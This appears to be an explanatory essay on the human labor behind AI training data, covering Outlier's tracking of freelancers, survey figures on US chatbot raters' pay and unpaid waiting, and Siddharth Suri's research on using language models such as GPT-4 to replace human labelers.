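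The most recent dispute is about surveillance. On October 27, 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria over Outlier, which by then had more than 900,000 freelancers. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), a summary of Reuters' reporting, says the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris-based collective, found they could use the recording to reconstruct a video of an entire work session. Workers also had to send identity documents and video of their faces to an outside company.

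Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* that no regulator had found wrongdoing by early November. The contributors' agreement is a fairly weak defense if workers who refuse the tracking lose access to the tasks.

### Raters in the United States

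Google has also used vendors for similar work in the United States. In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that raters from Appen and other contractors, who checked answers by Google's chatbot Bard, earned as little as $14 an hour and sometimes had only three minutes per answer. Google ended its contract with Appen in early 2024, but raters at other vendors described much the same job a year later.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is a survey by the Alphabet Workers Union, which belongs to the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, including many chatbot raters and taskers, and interviewed 15 of the respondents. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid.

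Paid hours leave out a good deal of the job:

| Unpaid or insecure time | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Wait at least three hours a week for tasks | 66% |
| Wait more than eight hours a week | 26% |
| Receive pay when no tasks are available | 30% |
| Receive no pay for qualification tests | 53% |
| Receive no pay for training | 26% |
| Have had a suspension | 31% |

A worker with the median pay and hours who also spent eight unpaid hours waiting would earn $11.76 for each hour at the computer. Time limits can reduce this further. A former Outlier worker described having two hours to trick a chatbot into misbehaving and earning nothing if the attempt failed.

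Some raters also see material as bad as anything in Sama's text-labeling project. One worker on Google projects described queues that included suicide and the sexual abuse of children, and said signing the consent form was mandatory. Sixty-two percent of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support. Some workers liked the work, or at least its flexibility. A third of respondents had a disability, and several said they could not manage a job outside the home.

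The percentages are a poor guide to American data workers as a whole. The organizers recruited through social media and worker networks, where people with complaints are probably more likely to respond, and a union has an interest in the result. They also combined chatbot raters with search raters, moderators and writers. Some of their figures are inconsistent, with independent contractors given as 23 percent of the sample in one place and 19 percent in another. But the respondents worked for 28 vendors, so unpaid waiting is unlikely to be limited to one company.

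Whichever figure is right, most respondents were employees, so strictly speaking they fall outside Gray and Suri's definition of ghost work, as Sama's staff did. Yet many of them still had unpaid time between tasks, which the book had treated as a consequence of having no ordinary employer.

### The missing evidence on ranking

All of this is thin evidence about the job of ranking a chatbot's answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and much less from preference ranking. Conditions at Sama are therefore not enough to establish what conditions are like for RLHF raters.

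Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk care about this gap because a rater's state of mind might affect the model. Suppose raters under strain make a fifth of all comparisons, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the more comforting of two answers. The dataset then shifts by 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points toward comforting answers. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions would not help, because the errors all favor comforting answers and so don't cancel out.

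The numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has shown that the effect occurs. To test it properly, researchers would need to know what each rater had recently read, how long they had been working, and whether they also did safety labeling, but public datasets rarely include this information.

Developers have also become less forthcoming. Chalkidis read the documentation for six families of models from five companies and found that most of the detail about annotators dates from 2022 and 2023. In 2024, Anthropic said only that several data work platforms engaged and managed its workers for Claude 3. Developers may be keeping the details secret, or they may have less human work to describe because they now use models for much of the labeling. We can learn little about Outlier's 900,000 people from the few dozen whom Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2022.

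### Writers, lawyers and programmers

As chatbots improved, their mistakes became harder to spot. It may take a lawyer, for example, to notice that a fluent answer about contract law is wrong. In May 2023 Scale began advertising for people with experience in law, chemistry, accounting, poetry and many other fields. Journalists joined too, and several told Nieman Lab that they had taken Outlier projects to supplement or replace their reporting income as jobs and freelance assignments became scarce.

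Surge AI, a rival that specializes in language work, also paid more than most task platforms. Lewis, who had been working on MTurk, got an invitation to one of the sites apparently run by Surge and often made around $30 an hour there. He tested chatbots for dangerous advice and held long technical conversations with them. These are the rates that Dzieza documented in 2023:

| Work | Hourly pay | Basis |
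|---|---|---|
| Remotasks annotation in Kenya | $1–3 | Workers' accounts |
| Remotasks annotation in the United States | $10–25 | Workers' accounts and job listings |
| Chatbot training for Surge, mostly in the United States | $15–30 | Workers' accounts |
| Poetry, for Scale | $25 | Job listing |
| Law, for Scale | $45 | Job listing |

Some specialist annotation paid $50 or more an hour. At that rate, the better-paid experts are not part of a low-paid underclass, and a single average for "AI trainers" would hide a more than tenfold gap in hourly pay. But advertised rates don't account for unpaid tests or weeks without a project, so they can overstate what workers earn. Experts also don't always get expert work. A biologist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people without advanced degrees did the same work, except for one task. A business specialist at Outlier complained that reviewers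 without business expertise had marked down the specialist's answers.

The shift toward experts fits Gray and Suri's paradox of automation's last mile fairly well. Dzieza found that when better AI made one kind of annotation obsolete, demand for more sophisticated kinds had so far gone up.

But the new tasks go to different people. At the end of 2022, taskers in Nairobi began to find their queues empty, and Remotasks closed its Kenyan boot camps. Joe, who had trained hundreds of taskers, rented an office and looked for contracts, but by mid-2023 he could keep only one full-time employee. A job teaching American law to a chatbot does not replace the job of a Kenyan who labeled clothes. The paradox may hold for human labor in total even if most of the people who did the earlier work lose their jobs.

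It is also unclear how long the pattern can last. Longreads, summarizing a later article by Dzieza, warns that any gig will last only until machines can mimic it, while people need years to develop expertise. A clothing labeler might learn another simple task in an afternoon, but a chemist whose specialty no longer needs human labels would need years to become a lawyer. Even if new tasks keep appearing, the same workers may not be qualified to do them.

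## What Suri has said and published since 2022

On May 4, 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Suri was due to give a public lecture at Carleton College in Minnesota called "Ghost Work: The Labor that Powers AI". Carleton's notice is partly in the first person, so he probably wrote at least some of it. He planned to introduce the people who train AI systems and step in when the software is unsure, and to show that requesters hold most of the power in these markets. Most of the research he planned to present came from the book. The notice's open-ended list of examples includes search, content moderation, image recognition and spam detection, but not chatbots. He may still have discussed them on the day.

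A search found no comments by Suri on ChatGPT's annotators, RLHF or the Kenyan reports. He could still have commented, for instance in a lecture or in "Defining our future with generative AI", a piece he published alone in Nature Computational Science in 2024. Most of his other work since 2022 is research papers with 5 to 33 authors, which are weaker evidence of his own views.

### ChatGPT against MTurk workers

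Weeks before the lecture, a draft study had suggested that chatbots could do some of this labor. *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) used tweets and news articles that political science students had labeled, mostly for an earlier project. The students had marked, for example, whether a text was about content moderation and which of 14 policy angles it took. The researchers gave the same written instructions to ChatGPT and to American MTurk workers with the "Masters" qualification. They treated the students' labels as correct and scored only the texts on which two students had agreed.

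Across 6,183 texts, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the MTurk workers. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the MTurk price.

ChatGPT was also more consistent. Two runs of ChatGPT gave a text the same label 91 or 97 percent of the time, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed, compared with 79 percent for two students and 56 percent for two MTurk workers. But consistent labels aren't necessarily accurate, because a model may repeat the same mistake. On a set of tweets from January 2023, ChatGPT was right only 59 percent of the time about whether a tweet was relevant, a yes-or-no question. Gilardi and colleagues attributed this to a lack of examples in the prompt.

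MTurk workers responded to the draft within days in Turkopticon's *Beware the Hype* (2023). Turkopticon, a group that campaigns for better conditions on the platform, objected that the study covered only tweets and had not been peer-reviewed. A revised version of *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (2022) also describes the study as using 2,382 tweets. Both objections were fair at the time, but the version published in a peer-reviewed journal in July included 1,606 newspaper articles.

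Turkopticon's other points have held up better. Its members complained that requesters blame workers for poor results when the real problem is a badly designed task. The study can't rule this out. The students had training while the MTurk workers had only the instructions, so some of the gap between the two groups may reflect preparation rather than ability. Turkopticon also pointed out that people had trained ChatGPT. The test depended on human labels as well, since ChatGPT's answers were checked against the students'. But this doesn't protect MTurk workers' income, because a model that relies on other people for its training and testing can still undercut those who sort tweets.

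### How TnT-LLM replaces most of the labeling

In March 2024 Suri became a co-author of a method for handing this kind of labeling to a model. Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024), in *TnT-LLM*, wanted to know what people used Bing Copilot for, Microsoft's search chatbot. The usual approach is for experts to draw up categories and for people to label a sample, from which a classifier then learns. Wan and colleagues considered this slow, expensive and prone to error, so they gave most of it to language models:

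1. A model summarizes each conversation in about 20 words, keeping whatever bears on the question, such as what the user wanted.
2. The model drafts a set of categories from the first 200 summaries. It then tries them on the next 200, notes where they fit badly and revises them, and continues in this way through the sample.
3. GPT-4 labels a larger sample, giving each conversation a main category and any others that apply.
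4. The researchers train a much simpler classifier on GPT-4's labels. Another program first turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the classifier learns which numbers go with which category. It can then label the remaining conversations cheaply.

To check GPT-4's labels, four of the authors labeled 400 English conversations themselves, by purpose (10 categories) and by subject (25 categories). Three people labeled each conversation, and the majority decided. Wan and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce:

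κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

| Label | Kappa between two people | Kappa between GPT-4 and the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Main subject | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Every purpose that applies | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Every subject that applies | 0.47 | 0.10 |

GPT-4 agreed with the majority on the main category at least as well as people agreed with each other. This comparison somewhat favors GPT-4, because a majority vote removes individual mistakes and so is easier to match than one person's label. GPT-4 did much worse when it had to pick every category that applied, mainly because it picked too many.

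The cheap classifier was about as accurate as GPT-4. One simple version matched the human majority on the main purpose of 65.8 percent of conversations, compared with 65.5 percent for GPT-4. It did a little worse on non-English conversations when the researchers used GPT-4's labels as the standard.

People still wrote the instructions, tidied up the categories and labeled the 400 test conversations, but they were Microsoft researchers, and the method didn't require a paid crowd. Crowd workers are the subject of Gray and Suri's book, but TnT-LLM treats them as a benchmark, citing earlier studies in which models matched or beat them, often for much less money. Suri was one of 14 authors, so the paper is not a statement of his views on labelers.

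A day after TnT-LLM, Suri and 13 colleagues submitted a paper on how people used the same product, with Suri as first author. *The Use of Generative Search Engines for Knowledge Work and Complex Tasks* (Suri, Counts et al., 2024) compared what people did with Bing Copilot and with ordinary Bing search, and found that they did more knowledge work with Copilot.

### Annotators in a review of inequality

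In June 2024, Suri and 32 co-authors published a review in the journal PNAS Nexus, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making* (Capraro, Lentsch et al., 2024). The review covers information, work, education and healthcare, then policy.

The section on work discusses people who use AI or compete with it, and does not mention annotators. It gives the example of a software company where an AI assistant helped customer service agents resolve about 14 percent more issues per hour on average, and helped less skilled or less experienced agents resolve about 34 percent more. Capraro and colleagues think AI could therefore narrow pay gaps, but warn that employers might instead treat workers as interchangeable and keep the gains.

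Annotators appear briefly in the policy section, in a passage on whose values a chatbot should follow. Capraro and colleagues warn that if developers use RLHF with whichever annotators are easiest to recruit, the model will learn from people with "unrepresentative biased views". The paper doesn't discuss annotators' pay or conditions.

The policy proposals are also aimed at other groups. They include equal tax treatment for hiring people and buying software, a say for workers in how AI changes their jobs, and "data unions" that could let consumers control their data and perhaps earn money from it. A labeler in Nairobi might benefit from a stronger voice at work, but Capraro and colleagues don't discuss that case. The omission is notable because the review is about inequality and one of its 33 authors co-wrote *Ghost Work*, though outsiders can't tell what any one author argued for.

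### Measuring which jobs AI can help with

Suri's most prominent recent project is a study of the occupations in which chatbots might be useful. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which Suri co-wrote with four others, analyzed two samples of about 100,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. The first sample was random, and the second contained only conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, as a check on whether the answers had helped.

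O\*NET, a US government database, breaks occupations into 332 work activities, such as responding to customer inquiries. The researchers used GPT-4o to match each conversation to these activities, treating the user's goal separately from the AI's action. If someone asks how to fix a printer, for example, the goal is to repair it and the AI's action is to give advice.

They then calculated an "AI applicability score" for each occupation:

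score = sum of (c × s × w) over the occupation's activities

Here c is the share of conversations in which the AI completed the task, s is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and w is the activity's importance to the job. An activity counts only if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of usage. Suppose a job has two equally important activities, and one never comes up in the conversations, so it adds nothing. If the AI completes the task in 80 percent of conversations about the other, and could handle at least a moderate part of the activity in 50 percent, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. The researchers calculate the score separately for goals and actions, then average the two.

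Translators, writers and customer service representatives scored near the top, and jobs with a lot of physical work near the bottom. Scores correlated only weakly with wages (0.13).

A high score does not mean a job will disappear. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers but made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers. The paper attracted a lot of discussion, and the researchers responded with *Applicability vs. job displacement*, a post that Microsoft credits to all five authors. Tomlinson, rather than Suri, told Fortune that the study was about how AI might change work, not which jobs it would replace.

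The paper also relies on the kind of labor the book described, except that a model now does it. The researchers compared the model's labels with people's on 195 conversations. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.51 between people, and about 0.40 between people and the model on the part of the set held out for testing. Raw agreement was well over 90 percent, but that is easy to achieve. If three of the 332 activities apply to a conversation, a program that always answered "no" would be right about 99 percent of the time. The kappas were moderate partly because the categories overlapped, so many cases had no clearly correct answer.

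### Labels that nobody can check

By 2026 the same group was using machines to label text that no person was allowed to read. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers. Suri was one of 12 authors. To protect customers' privacy, the conversations stayed in a closed system that released only totals and percentages.

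The researchers could not create categories by reading these chats, so they ran TnT-LLM on a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and combined the results with categories from product managers. A small model, GPT-4.1-mini, then classified one prompt from each conversation by purpose. Almost 60 percent of the prompts in the main sample were requests for information or for help improving existing text.

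The weak point is the accuracy of the labels. The researchers had tuned the purpose labels on the public ChatGPT conversations. For the work-activity labels, they rely on earlier checks by Tomlinson and colleagues, which involved a different model and a consumer chatbot. Mistakes peculiar to office chats could easily go unnoticed. Microsoft's privacy rules excluded human labelers, so the model did work that would otherwise have gone undone and probably didn't take anyone's job.

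Machine labeling is therefore routine in 2026 for sorting large amounts of text into categories, at least in this kind of research. Its reliability still varies with the task. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025) answer "Sometimes" in the subtitle of *Are chatbots reliable text annotators?*, and they also worry that closed products like ChatGPT make research harder to reproduce. Most published comparisons used models now years out of date, and current ones would very likely do better. These comparisons also provide little evidence about harder work, such as ranking long answers or writing new ones, which Outlier's freelancers still do.

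### From the people who make AI to the people who use it

In June 2026 Suri had a one-month writing residency at the Paris Institute for Advanced Studies (Paris IAS). Paris IAS's *Measuring and Shaping the Effects of AI on Society* (2026), the announcement of his June 5 online talk, describes a plan to choose one area, such as education, the economy or health, and develop ways to measure how AI affects it, with the aim of steering those effects toward "broadly positive and equitable outcomes". Annotation is not among the examples, though "the economy" could include it.

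Suri changed subjects gradually. According to the institute's biography, he first studied networks, then ran online experiments on MTurk, which led him to study the workers themselves. During and after the COVID-19 pandemic he turned to the future of work, publishing a 2021 paper on how remote work affected collaboration, and most recently to AI's effects on society. So he had begun to study office workers before ChatGPT existed. The Carleton lecture shows that he had not dropped ghost work by 2023, but his main papers since then have been about the people who use AI.

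Gray has a different concern about office workers. In *The Future of Workers and AI*, an undated essay for the Aspen Institute that discusses ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, she argues that workers should control the data their jobs generate and be able to bargain collectively over it. She points out that language models come from huge numbers of other people's past decisions, down to which word to type next. An employer can use similar records to reward people, or to monitor and fire them.

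She compares this with Frederick Winslow Taylor, who timed factory workers with a stopwatch to eliminate wasted motion. His routines did not account for broken machines or the ways workers got around them. Gray expects AI built on workplace data to have the same flaw unless workers help design it. She offers as a model community health organizations in California that are working with her team on data trusts they would run themselves. Clients could check how the trusts used their data and withdraw consent. She also wants a ban on employers tracking people outside the workplace.

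Gray's subject has widened too, since the essay is not about paid labelers. But she has kept the book's question of who has power over the work, while Suri's recent papers mostly measure what people do with the technology. Both approaches are relevant to the Copilot research, in which Counts and colleagues analyzed what employees typed at work, with approval from Microsoft's privacy and compliance reviewers. They reported only figures that combined at least five users from five organizations, which protects individuals from exposure. Gray goes further and asks that employees have a say in what anyone builds from their data.
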